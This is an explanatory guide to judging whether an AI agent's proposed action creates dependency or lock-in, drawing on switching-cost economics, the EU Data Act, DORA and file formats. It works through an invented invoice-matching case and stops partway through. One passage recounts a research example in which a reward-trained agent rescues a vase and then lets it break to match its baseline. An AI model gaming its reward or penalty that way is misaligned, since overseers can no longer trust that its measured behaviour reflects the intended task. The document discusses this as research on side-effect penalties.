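# How to test whether an AI agent's action creates dependency or lock-in

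## What dependency and lock-in mean, and what an agent can see before it acts

Dependency means that a person, organisation or process needs a component to keep doing something it must do. Lock-in is a dependency so difficult or expensive to end that people stay even when they would prefer an alternative. Sociologists and economists have studied both for decades, mostly in dealings between people and between firms. The same questions now apply to AI agents, which are software systems that use one or more AI models to take actions, such as editing files or sending payments, as well as to produce text. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines an agent more broadly, as any automated entity that senses and responds to its surroundings and acts to reach goals. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adopts that definition.

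An agent that takes over a task can leave people unable to do without it. Somebody may have asked for every step, and every step may have worked, so a test that looks for errors will find none. The trouble starts later, when the agent is unavailable or its supplier doubles the price, and by then decision time has passed. Decision time is the moment before an agent or a person acts, when they can still change or drop the action without losing anything. An indicator is an observable sign that an action would increase dependency or lock-in. Some indicators can be observed much earlier than others, and this difference causes much of the difficulty in testing for dependency and lock-in.

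### How dependency and lock-in differ

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that A's dependence on B rises with A's investment in goals that B helps A reach, and falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. Emerson also considered how hard the alternatives are to use, so a second employer at the far end of the country does little for an employee's independence. Emerson's actors were people and groups, but the scheme also applies fairly well to software. A firm that automates its supplier payments needs them made no more urgently than before, but it can become more dependent on the software if its other ways of paying disappear.

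How often people use something is a poor guide to whether they depend on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, rated users' reliance on a four-level scale based on how they cope without access. The scale runs from users who treat the assistant as one tool among many and function normally without it to users who cannot function without it. Someone who opens the assistant forty times a day may still be at the lowest level.

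Household electricity shows how dependency can exist without lock-in. A household needs an electricity supplier, but it can switch to a different one. According to the European Commission's *Protecting and empowering energy consumers*, new EU rules are due to cut the technical part of a switch, registering the new supplier at the household's meter, to 24 hours by the end of 2026. The Commission puts the saving from moving to the cheapest supplier at €150 to €200 a year. Leaving the grid is harder, so a reviewer has to specify whether they mean the supplier or the grid before judging whether the household is locked in.

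The definition makes lock-in a kind of dependency, and in most firms it is one, but the ordinary use of the word also covers people who are kept by the cost of leaving with something they don't need. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case over Adobe's annual software plan, under which a customer who cancelled in the first year owed half of the remaining monthly payments. The complaint alleged that Adobe hid this fee and made cancellation difficult. Suppose a customer uses the software only to retouch holiday photographs for pleasure, and so doesn't need it. The plan costs $60 a month with eight months remaining, and a rival program that the customer likes better costs $35 a month (the prices are invented). The customer stays because that costs $480, while leaving costs $520, made up of a $240 fee and $280 for the rival. In March 2026, Adobe agreed to a proposed order, subject to the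 court's approval, that would require it to disclose such fees before enrolment and offer easy cancellation, according to the Justice Department's *Adobe Agrees to $150 Million Settlement and Injunction to Resolve Alleged Violations*.

Lock-in usually begins with a first purchase. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, note that when switching is expensive, a buyer is in effect acquiring a series of goods, though the contract often covers only the present one. Sellers compete for the buyer before that first purchase and have much less reason to do so afterwards. This is the economic case for checking for lock-in when the decision is made. They also remark that lock-in "is seldom absolute", so it is usually more sensible to ask how much leaving would cost than whether it is possible.

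Using an AI service can lock a firm in, but it doesn't always. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that writes its own software with AI help can leave its AI provider more easily than a firm that rents a finished application can leave its vendor, because several providers offer comparable models and the code stays portable. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how the same firm could lose that advantage by fitting its agents' workflows, knowledge bases and evaluation procedures to one provider's model. In both accounts, the difficulty of leaving comes from what the firm has tailored to the provider, so the use of a provider's model is little evidence of lock-in by itself.

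### The baseline

Before any agent arrives, most working organisations already depend on a bank, an email service and, quite often, the one person who knows how the stockroom is arranged. A reviewer who only looks for dependencies will therefore learn nothing about the agent's action. The reviewer needs to measure what the action changes, compared with a baseline of what would happen without it. In an environmental assessment, for example, a developer describes the site as it is and also how it would probably develop if nobody built anything.

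The choice of baseline matters more than it seems to. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested different baselines for agents that learn from rewards in small simulated worlds. They subtracted a penalty, β·d, from the agent's reward, where d is the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state, and β sets how much that distance counts.

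A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline counts every irreversible change against the agent, including changes the agent did not cause. In one test environment, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. An agent under this penalty takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person eats the sushi. A reviewer in an office would make a similar mistake by comparing an agent's proposal with today's staffing when an employee is about to retire anyway. The reviewer would then blame the agent for a loss of knowledge that the retirement was going to cause.

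Comparing the outcome with inaction, meaning the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, solves the sushi problem but creates another. In a second example, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it to its destruction. The vase breaks in this baseline, so the agent can collect its reward, then put the vase back and let it break to make the world match the baseline again.

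Krakovna and colleagues preferred a stepwise version, which compares the present state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it. On its own, this version misses delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The researchers therefore project both states forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare the two futures.

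Detecting dependency relies almost entirely on that forward projection, because people come to need a thing gradually. Projection is also where the simulated world differs most from an office. The belt moves one square at a time, so it is easy to compute where the vase will be in five steps. There is no comparable calculation for whether two employees will keep practising a task they no longer have to do.

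A reviewer who uses the stepwise comparison to approve actions one at a time can also miss a large dependency. If an agent connects its output to ten programs one after another, each step adds only one connection, and no step looks large. The simulations add up the penalties from every step, but a reviewer who approves each step separately has no such total to look at. The reviewer does better to treat the whole proposal as one action and ask what the organisation would have looked like over the same months without any of it.

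### What is within reach at decision time

An agent working in a firm can typically see the files it may open, the configuration and logs of the systems it touches, its own permissions, and its conversation with whoever assigned the task. From these it can learn which format a program saves its data in, which other programs opened a file last month, and whether it could delete the original file. It usually has no information about how skilled the staff are, what contracts the firm has signed with its suppliers, or what other companies plan to do with their products and prices. It also can't observe most of the harm from lock-in before it acts, because that harm would come later.

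A person can fill some of these gaps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that sorts agents by the role left to the user, describes designs in which the agent does most of the planning and consults the user for preferences, expert knowledge and things only the user has, such as sign-in credentials. The essay doesn't settle when an agent should consult the user. Dependency makes it hard to write a rule for this, because the agent can finish the task without the missing information and so never runs into an obstacle that would prompt a question.

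A conversation alone provides limited evidence. Sharma and colleagues had only single transcripts, so they mostly measured the potential for users to lose control of their own judgements and actions. They found signs that people had actually acted against their own values, such as expressions of regret, in 0.018% of conversations. They treat that figure as a lower bound, since a person who regrets following an assistant's advice may never return to say so. An agent deciding whether to act has even less evidence, because neither the action nor any regret has happened yet.

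This is a small instance of a general problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, we know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it, and by the time those effects are clear, change is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, accepts the difficulty but finds the advice incomplete. Making a decision easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of the mistakes that might need correcting. If prediction were as hopeless as Collingridge held, we would have no reason to prefer the flexible option. Croy argues that the effects of most technologies are partly predictable, and that the useful work is to find out how much we can predict in each case.

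An agent can probably foresee some kinds of dependency and lock-in better than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control has gone better where the mechanism of harm was already familiar, even when the technology was new, and worse where the harm depended on how people responded. An AI agent's proposal carries both kinds of risk. A file format that only one company's software can open makes it hard to switch software for the same reason it did thirty years ago. It is harder to predict how a team will behave after a year of not doing a job.

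Indicators can accordingly carry one of four labels, or observability classes, according to how anyone could come to know them.

- Readable now: the agent or reviewer can look it up directly. The format in which a program saves its records is an example.
- Computable from a model: the answer follows from a description of the system, though nobody has written it down. Given a map of which programs use which database, one can work out what would stop if the database failed. ("Model" here means such a map, and has nothing to do with an AI model.)
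- Answerable by a person: somebody knows, but the agent has no access to it. A payroll manager can tell you whether anyone in the office has ever run the payroll by hand.
- Visible only later: nobody knows yet. How well a translator works unaided after a year with a translation tool is something one can find out only by waiting and then testing.

The last class matters more for agents than for most software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, reports that after a system had performed as expected for months, users withdrew from supervising it, though they were still supposed to. The habit formed gradually, so a log would not have shown it at any single moment.

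The labels can change with the situation. A supply contract in the finance director's cabinet is "answerable by a person", but it becomes "readable now" once someone scans it into a shared folder. Asking a person does not always produce knowledge, either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, in human oversight generally, approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome.

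### Dependency that is worth accepting

Dependency is not in itself a fault. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not count it as a loss of power over one's life when people gain satellite navigation and lose the ability to navigate by the stars. Sienicki and Sienicki, who write about the permanent loss of human control, say that delegation alone does not amount to it, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of a replacement. Lock-in does not necessarily leave buyers worse off either. Farrell and Klemperer explain that in the simplest economic models, sellers compete so hard for the first sale that buyers receive in advance as much as they will later overpay. They think this seldom happens in practice, but the possibility is enough to rule out a blanket prohibition on lock-in.

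A positive result on a check is therefore a reason to look more closely or ask someone, and the firm may still go ahead afterward.

### The running example: invoice matching

In this invented case, a firm receives 900 invoices a month from its suppliers. Before the firm pays them, two clerks match the invoices, which means comparing each one with the order the firm placed and the record of what arrived. The clerks follow a written procedure and keep the results in a shared CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. Payments must go out within five working days.

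An AI agent with access to these files proposes to take over the work. It would match the invoices every night through a single model provider and store its rules, including any it learns on the job, in that provider's own memory format. It would feed the results directly into five of the firm's other processes. It would archive the written procedure, and the clerks would be free for other work. This would save 150 staff hours a month, or ten minutes an invoice.

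The proposal is ordinary. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses a procurement agent that matches invoices and flags exceptions, without anyone approving each step, as its standard example of a highly agentic system. The baseline is how the firm would operate over the coming months if it kept the two clerks, the CSV file and the procedure. That arrangement has its own dependencies, beginning with the clerks. Eight indicators help compare the proposal with the baseline: switching costs, exit options, file formats, fallback procedures, concentration of knowledge, the number of dependents, single points of failure and loss of human skill. When it decides, the agent can read the CSV file, the procedure and its own proposed configuration. It can read the contract with the model provider only if someone has filed it where the agent is allowed to look, and it cannot look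 up how well the clerks will match invoices a year from now.

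## Switching costs: companies that change AI supplier

A switching cost is the money, time and disruption needed to move from one supplier or system to another. Much of it is unbilled staff time. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to investments that a buyer makes in one seller and would have to repeat for another. For example, an office that has spent a month learning one accounting program would lose that investment by changing programs.

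Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. A customer who has learned two suppliers' systems can return to the first without learning it again. Transactional costs recur with every switch, as when a customer has to return rented equipment and rent it from another supplier. Contracts also create switching costs, such as the free flights a passenger gives up by changing airlines.

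Switching costs also change over time. Singh (2000), in *Achieving Customer Lock-In*, lists seven sources of lock-in identified by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian: contracts, durable equipment, training, stored data, specialised suppliers, the effort of searching for another seller, and loyalty programmes. The cost of breaking a contract falls as the contract runs out, and the cost of abandoning equipment falls as it ages. The costs tied to training and stored data usually rise, because people get used to a system and accumulate records that they would have to convert. An AI agent that learns rules on the job belongs with these, so the cost of leaving it is probably lowest in the first week.

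### How much a supplier can add to the price

Suppose any supplier can serve a customer for $100 a year, and moving to a rival would cost the customer $30 (the figures are invented). After the customer signs, a rival's $100 offer costs them $130 including the move, so the current supplier can charge anything just below $130 without losing them. This is the core of Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model. Competition for the first sale brings the first year's price down to $70, so the customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as they would without switching costs. Printers follow the same pattern. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, describes a $150 printer whose replacement cartridges cost $50.

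The $30 is a total, so the surcharge per month depends on how long the customer expects to go on paying it. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, work this out for an internet provider whose customers stay indefinitely:

p = c + (r / (1 + r)) · s

Here p is the monthly price, c the monthly cost of providing the service, r the monthly interest rate and s the switching cost. At an interest rate of 1% a month, a supplier can charge a customer whose switching cost is $101 a permanent surcharge of at most $1 a month. A permanent surcharge of $2 a month would cost the customer $202 in today's money, so the customer would do better to pay the $101 and switch.

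Klemperer points out that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers most easily when it negotiates each price separately. If it charges everyone the same price, it must weigh the profit from existing customers against the loss of new customers who would be put off by a high price. This gives some protection to a small firm that pays a model provider's published rate.

A customer can pay a surcharge even if the supplier never raises its price, because the surcharge depends on the gap between that price and a rival's. Some rivals have cut AI prices steeply. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. A GPT-4o customer who preferred DeepSeek-V3 but could not afford to switch was therefore paying a surcharge.

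### What companies report

Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*, presents a survey that the software company Zapier commissioned in January and February 2026. The respondents were 542 US executives and other decision-makers whose organisations paid for at least one AI service. Of these, 89% thought they could change AI supplier within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do so in a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of those, 42% said the move went smoothly, and the other 58% said it failed outright or took significantly more effort than expected.

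Zapier sells automation software that connects AI models to other programs, and the article recommends it as a remedy for lock-in. Flanigan treats the 42% as evidence against the confidence shown by the 89%, but the 89% figure is about how long a move takes and the 42% figure is about how smoothly it goes. A move can take three weeks and still cause a good deal of trouble. The 58% also combines companies that gave up with companies that succeeded after more work than planned.

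If the percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 55% of respondents had tried to move and still believed they could do it within four weeks. That is at least five in six of those who had tried, so a difficult move apparently did little to change most people's time estimates. Zapier asked all its questions in the same week, so the survey doesn't compare forecasts with results. However, a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *企業換AI供應商落差大 僅四成順利轉移引發綁架警訊* (2026), describes the 89% as what executives had originally expected.

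*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a later survey with more direct questions about the work. In October 2026, the trade publication VentureBeat questioned people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. About 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year and kept the rest of the application. Of these, 70% needed a few weeks or more of additional engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% needed almost none. A month is therefore a fair guess for most companies but too low for more than a third. Some of these companies may have moved to a newer model from the same supplier, so the figures could understate the work of changing supplier.

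Companies cannot always put off changing models, because providers withdraw old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts this cycle at roughly 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined 3,933 changes that developers of open-source applications made after such withdrawals. Of the 2,236 changes that named the new model, only 8% switched to a different provider, while 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers whose application had broken were no more likely to switch providers. These results are consistent with lock-in, but also with most developers being content with the successor model.

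### Why an AI system is hard to move

Many companies send their requests through a gateway, which lets an engineer change the model by editing one line of code. Most of the work of switching is in adapting what the company has built around the model. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an application built around one model's peculiarities may be costly to "transplant".

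Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do, are the most obvious example of what a company may have to rewrite when it changes AI supplier. Two models can respond differently to the same prompt. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, the analyst Mike Gualtieri imagines a pricing agent that unexpectedly lowers a price after a change of model, so that the company sells 10,000 items at the wrong price. A company also can't judge a new model fairly with a prompt written for the old one, so it has to do some of the rewriting before it knows whether the move is worthwhile. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* notes that the old model's output at least gives the company a standard to compare against.

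Evaluations, which are collections of test cases with known good answers, make switching models much easier. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model for the first time, and then built a set of tests. Its engineers run the tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, repeat until everything passes, and then check that the existing workload still runs properly. This cut the time for a move to a couple of weeks. Much of the first move's cost was therefore a learning cost in Farrell and Klemperer's sense. Few of the open-source developers in *When the Model Retires* seem to have built such tests. Only 4.5% of the notes they attached to their changes mentioned an evaluation suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of testing.

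An agent also needs connections to other programs. A shared standard called the Model Context Protocol makes these easier to move, but according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, the software that runs the agent still handles sign-in and model choice partly in its provider's own way. Fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further on its own examples, are harder to replace. Kimberly Bloomston of the software company 6sense told IT Brew that her company minimizes its use of fine-tuned models and of search indexes and prompts fitted to one model. 商傳媒 also counts staff working habits as a switching cost, and engineers can't convert those for a new supplier.

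Moving a conversation's text to another supplier may cost very little. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the price of continuing a long conversation with one provider and of sending its whole history to another. The first provider gave a large discount on text it had recently processed and still held in temporary storage. For a history of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), the second provider's rate was about 20 times that discounted rate, and its model split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. But the second provider was about 44% cheaper than the first provider's undiscounted charge, so between these two, a customer who moved the history lost only a temporary discount.

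### The argument that agents will do the moving

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect most switching costs to disappear. They argue that people typically stay with a bank or payroll system they would like to leave because switching is a hassle. Somebody has to transfer years of records, redirect regular payments, redo the settings, keep the auditors satisfied and notify everyone concerned. These tasks are complicated, but they suit AI agents because each has a clear test of success, such as whether the data arrived or the payment went through. An agent could match the old system's data fields to the new one's, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. As agents become cheaper, the switching cost approaches zero, and suppliers that relied on the hassle of switching to keep their customers can no longer do so.

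Catalini and colleagues think two obstacles to switching would remain. A supplier may hold information that the customer cannot export, such as a history of interactions that makes the supplier's model work better, and other people may refuse to move. They expect agents to weaken even the second obstacle, because an agent can keep a customer active on several networks at once, so the customer can join a new one without leaving the old one.

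Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, concludes that small businesses can negotiate harder with their suppliers because AI now does the tedious part of a migration. On the economists' model, this is true even for a customer who never moves, because the cost of leaving limits what the supplier can charge.

Some companies do switch AI suppliers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions that the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. The paper also cites usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, as a sign of switching costs. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there at an average of $1.86 per million, although open models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. This is weak evidence of switching costs, because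 changing models on OpenRouter is easy and buyers may have wanted the better model.

The surveys show that switching costs had not disappeared by October 2026, but they don't refute Catalini and colleagues. Neither Flanigan nor Marshall reports whether companies used agents to carry out the move, and some of the moves in Marshall's figures date from late 2025.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that agents will make work cheap faster than people can check it, so human checking will become the scarce resource. Replacing one AI agent with another consists largely of checking. Even if all the data transfers safely, someone has to confirm that the new model treats a half-delivered order as the old one did. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* adds that coding agents still struggle to migrate older systems that contain undocumented dependencies and unwritten business rules. The case for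 low switching costs is therefore good for records and connections, but much weaker for behaviour that a system has learned.

### The invoice-matching proposal

The agent in the running example proposes to keep its matching rules in the provider's own memory format. Suppose that rebuilding the rules for another provider would take 300 hours, or 60 if they were in a plain file, and that staff time costs $40 an hour. The figures below show how much more than a rival the provider could charge each month before switching would save the company money. The one-year and three-year figures ignore interest, and the permanent one uses Shapiro and Varian's formula with interest at 1% a month.

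| | Provider's format | Plain file |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rebuild | 300 hours | 60 hours |
| Switching cost | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| Monthly surcharge over one year | $1,000 | $200 |
| Monthly surcharge over three years | $333 | $67 |
| Permanent monthly surcharge | $119 | $24 |

These figures are upper limits. A rival that offered $5,000 worth of free setup would reduce the first switching cost to $7,000 and the one-year surcharge to $583. Switching also costs less when the provider withdraws the model, because the firm then has to test a replacement whether it leaves or stays. If testing accounts for 50 of the 300 hours, leaving at that point takes 250 hours more than staying, at a cost of $10,000.

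The proposal would still be worthwhile with the $1,000 surcharge. The agent would save 150 hours a month, worth $6,000 before the provider's fees, and the surcharge would take a sixth of that. But $800 of the surcharge comes from the choice of file format, which the agent can change when it makes the decision. A cheaper migration agent might not help much later, because Catalini and colleagues expect information like the rules stuck in a provider's memory to keep customers locked in, unless the firm has a legal right to a usable export.

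For this calculation, the agent can already read the proposed storage format, the five processes that would receive the results, and the provider's published price. A manager can supply the hourly cost of staff, and any exit fee if the agent can't open the contract. The agent can roughly estimate the time needed to rebuild today's rules by counting the rules in the clerks' procedure and multiplying by the hours each would take, though the hours per rule are a guess until somebody times a few. Nobody can know yet how many rules the agent will have learned after a year, or what rivals will charge by then.

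Such an estimate is probably too low. It includes only the rules that exist today, and the agent will keep adding more. It also leaves out undocumented changes, such as the small adaptations Flanigan mentions, which people never wrote down because they considered them temporary. The surrounding work can easily cost more than the visible price. Varian cites a study in which installing a company-wide business system cost eleven times as much as the software. If rebuilding actually took 600 hours, the one-year surcharge would double to $2,000 a month.

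The firm can measure part of this instead of guessing. The clerks' CSV file records how they matched about 900 invoices a month, so those matches can be used as test cases, except where the clerks made mistakes. Before approving the proposal, the firm could run a few hundred of those invoices through a second provider's model and measure how long it takes to get the same results.

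## Exit rights and file formats: the EU Data Act and DORA

A customer has an exit option if it can actually leave an arrangement within a stated time. The firm in the running example could test this by handing the agent's work to a second provider, but it would first have to get its records and rules out of the original system. The EU's Data Act requires suppliers of cloud computing and similar services to let customers leave with their data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier. Both laws divide the ability to leave into specific conditions, many of which a reviewer can check before anyone signs a contract.

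### Leaving a supplier under the Data Act

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. One chapter (official text on EUR-Lex) covers switching between "data processing services", which give customers on-demand network access to shared computing resources. The chapter protects customers in the EU even if their supplier operates from elsewhere.

Article 25 sets a timetable that the supplier must write into the contract. The notice period can be two months at most. The supplier then has up to 30 days to complete the move, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. A firm that gives notice on 1 February 2027 could be out by 1 May and could retrieve any remaining data until at least 31 May. If the supplier can justify that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months, which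 would move the exit date to 1 November. These periods suit a planned exit but are far too long to help in an outage.

The customer can take its "exportable data", which covers its inputs and outputs and anything else that its use of the service generated indirectly or jointly with the supplier. It excludes the intellectual property and trade secrets of the supplier and third parties. An agent's learned rules probably count as exportable, since they come from the firm's invoices and corrections, but a supplier might argue that its way of storing them is a trade secret. The contract must list every category of data that the customer can take and every category that the supplier withholds to protect its trade secrets. A reviewer can check both lists for the agent's memory, and should ask about it if it is on neither.

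The supplier's other duties depend on what it sells. A company that rents out bare servers and storage must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" at the new supplier. The Act defines this as a minimum level of functionality at which the new service gives a "materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" for the features that both services share. Suppliers of finished software have a lighter duty. They must not obstruct functional equivalence, and they must provide free open interfaces, which are documented connections that other programs can use to fetch the data. If the EU has published no common standard for that type of service, they must also export the data on request in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". A provider that stores an agent's rules probably belongs with the software suppliers. Its customer would then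 have a right to a readable file, but not to active help in making another system produce the same results from it.

Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge for a switch, but only what it directly costs them. From that date they may not charge at all. But the Act's definition of switching charges excludes ordinary service fees and early termination penalties, so a fee like the one in the Adobe case could fall outside the ban. Article 29 requires suppliers to tell customers about such penalties before they sign and, where relevant, to give information about services that are very complex or costly to leave.

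The ban on charges doesn't apply if a supplier has built most of a service's main features for one customer and doesn't sell the service widely. None of the chapter applies to trial versions that a supplier provides for testing and for a limited time.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

As of December 2026, the whole switching chapter applies except the complete ban on charges, which takes effect in a few weeks. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that revises several EU digital laws, but they have not become law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.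 Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that this should happen in February.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would exempt two groups of suppliers from most of the switching rules: those that have adapted most of a service to a particular customer, and those that are small, medium-sized or slightly larger companies. The exemptions would cover only contracts concluded on or before 12 September 2025, so they would not affect a firm that signs a contract now. Suppliers of rented infrastructure would get neither exemption, and the limits on switching charges would still apply to all suppliers.

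The same draft would confirm that suppliers can include proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, provided the penalties don't obstruct switching. This would affect new customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* that the preamble to the current Act already acknowledges such penalties, so the amendment would mainly strengthen their legal basis.

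Greenberg Traurig also lists questions that the amendments leave open, including whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand the transfer of its data while the contract continues. Lawyers also disagree about which software services the switching chapter covers, so a reviewer can't assume that it covers a particular AI provider and would do better to get the same rights written into the contract. Mondaq's *Data Act deep dive part 3 switching interoperability* mentions that a Commission expert group has published standard clauses for this purpose.

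### Exit plans under DORA

DORA approaches the problem from the customer's side. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, it aims to make sure that banks, insurers, investment firms and similar companies can withstand and recover from disruptions to their computer systems. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025.

Article 28, which Springlex (2022) reprints, requires these companies to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must take account of risks at the supplier, especially the supplier's possible failure. The company must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking the rules that apply to it or giving its clients a worse service. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier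 or back in-house, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

The companies must also assess dependence before they sign. *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (Springlex, 2022) requires a company considering a contract for such a service to check whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the company would end up with several such contracts with the same supplier or with closely connected ones. If so, it must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using a different supplier, but DORA does not forbid the contract.

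The firm in the running example isn't a financial company, but it can use these questions too. Its agent can find its own model provider in its configuration, but it would have to ask a manager whether the firm's customer-service software and payroll service run on the same provider's models, because the invoices for those products may not list the provider.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that an AI system supporting a financial service clearly falls under DORA, and that many firms probably don't treat it that way. The people who check whether an AI model is fair and accurate usually work in a different department from those who plan for disruption, and the two groups rarely share a list of systems. A model can therefore pass every quality review while the firm has no rehearsed plan for working without the model's provider. Shelby infers this from how firms divide responsibility,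 not from a count of failed exit plans. The inference is plausible and consistent with the Zapier survey, in which many companies had trouble when they tried to move between AI platforms.

DORA leaves some room for exit plans that have hardly been tried in practice, because how much testing is sufficient depends partly on the company's size and risks. Managers could talk through a plan in a meeting, agree that each step looks sensible, and still not know whether another program can open the exported file.

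An exit plan also needs a trigger, and Shelby describes a failure that might not set it off. If a provider changes its model, the system may keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers gradually get worse. Outage monitoring would not detect this, so a firm whose plan starts only when the service stops would stay with the provider despite having good reason to leave.

### What makes a format proprietary

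A format is proprietary to the extent that one company controls who can read and write it. The three signs of this are an unpublished specification, files that only the company's own program can handle, and a licence that limits what others may do with the format.

These signs don't always occur together. For many years Microsoft did not openly publish the specification of its .doc format, but developers of rival word processors worked out enough of its structure by examining files that their programs could open most documents. Anyone could obtain the MP3 specification, and plenty of programs played the files, yet companies that built MP3 software or devices generally needed a patent licence until the licensing programme ended in 2017.

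A published specification that only one program follows may leave out details that its developers take for granted, and nobody will notice the gaps until someone else tries to write a program from it. An agent can look up the specification and the licence and list the programs that are supposed to open the file, but it has to test whether they open it correctly.

Under the Data Act, suppliers must keep an online register of the data structures and formats in which they export data. The requirement that a format be commonly used should rule out most files that only one program can open. But the Act doesn't oblige suppliers to hand over their own protected technology, so a customer may receive a converted version of the stored data instead of the original.

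Data can lose meaning even in an open format. A basic CSV file, for example, doesn't record whether a column holds text, numbers or dates, so a spreadsheet program may turn order number 00417 into 417, or read 03/04/2026 as 3 April when the sender meant 4 March. Spreadsheets caused geneticists so much trouble by changing the gene name SEPT2 into a date that the committee that names human genes renamed it SEPTIN2.

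An exported file can also be unaltered and still be useless. Suppose an invoice has the status "3", and only the old program's code shows that 3 means "held until the rest of the order arrives". The export then includes the number without its meaning. An agent would find nothing wrong by reading the file's specification, because the problem appears only when a second program tries to do the old one's work with the file.

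### The round-trip test

An agent can therefore ask three questions about a proposed system. Does the supplier document a way to export the data? Does the export include the rules, the history and the agent's memory as well as the raw records? Can a second program produce the same results from the export? Reading the documentation and the contract may answer the first two questions, but the third needs a trial.

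1. List everything the work relies on. For an agent, this means the records, the rules it applies, the corrections people have made and their reasons, and whatever else it keeps in memory.
2. Set aside some past cases with known correct answers, and decide how many the second program must get right.
3. Run these cases through the original system twice. AI models can give different answers to the same input, so the differences between the two runs show how much disagreement to expect even without a move.
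4. Export the data by the documented route, without any help that an ordinary customer wouldn't get.
5. Load the export into a second program that has no connection to the original system, and give it the test cases.
6. Compare the results case by case, and trace each difference to a cause, such as a missing rule, an altered value or a difference between the two AI models.
7. Export the data again from the second program and compare this file with the first export. This completes the round trip, and it reveals any information that the second program dropped without affecting the test results.

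The sample in the second step should include rare cases added by hand, because a random sample can miss them. Suppose a rule applies to one invoice in 900. The chance that a random sample of 300 invoices contains no example of it is (899/900)³⁰⁰, or about 72%, and the second program could then get full marks without the rule. The clerks are likely to remember which rare cases caused trouble.

Like the Data Act's definition of functional equivalence, the test compares what two systems do with the same input. The test is stricter in one respect, because the Act's definition covers only the features that both services share. If the new service can't handle part-deliveries at all, the definition doesn't cover that gap, but the firm would still have to deal with the invoices.

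### Running the test on the invoice proposal

The agent has not learned any rules before the firm approves the proposal, so the firm has to let it learn some first. Suppose the agent matches last month's 900 invoices as a rehearsal while the clerks correct its mistakes, and ends up with 40 rules in the provider's memory format. (All the results in this example are invented.) One rule deals with a supplier that bills for boxes of 12 bottles, while the warehouse counts single bottles. Another allows a haulage company to exceed the agreed price by up to 2% for fuel.

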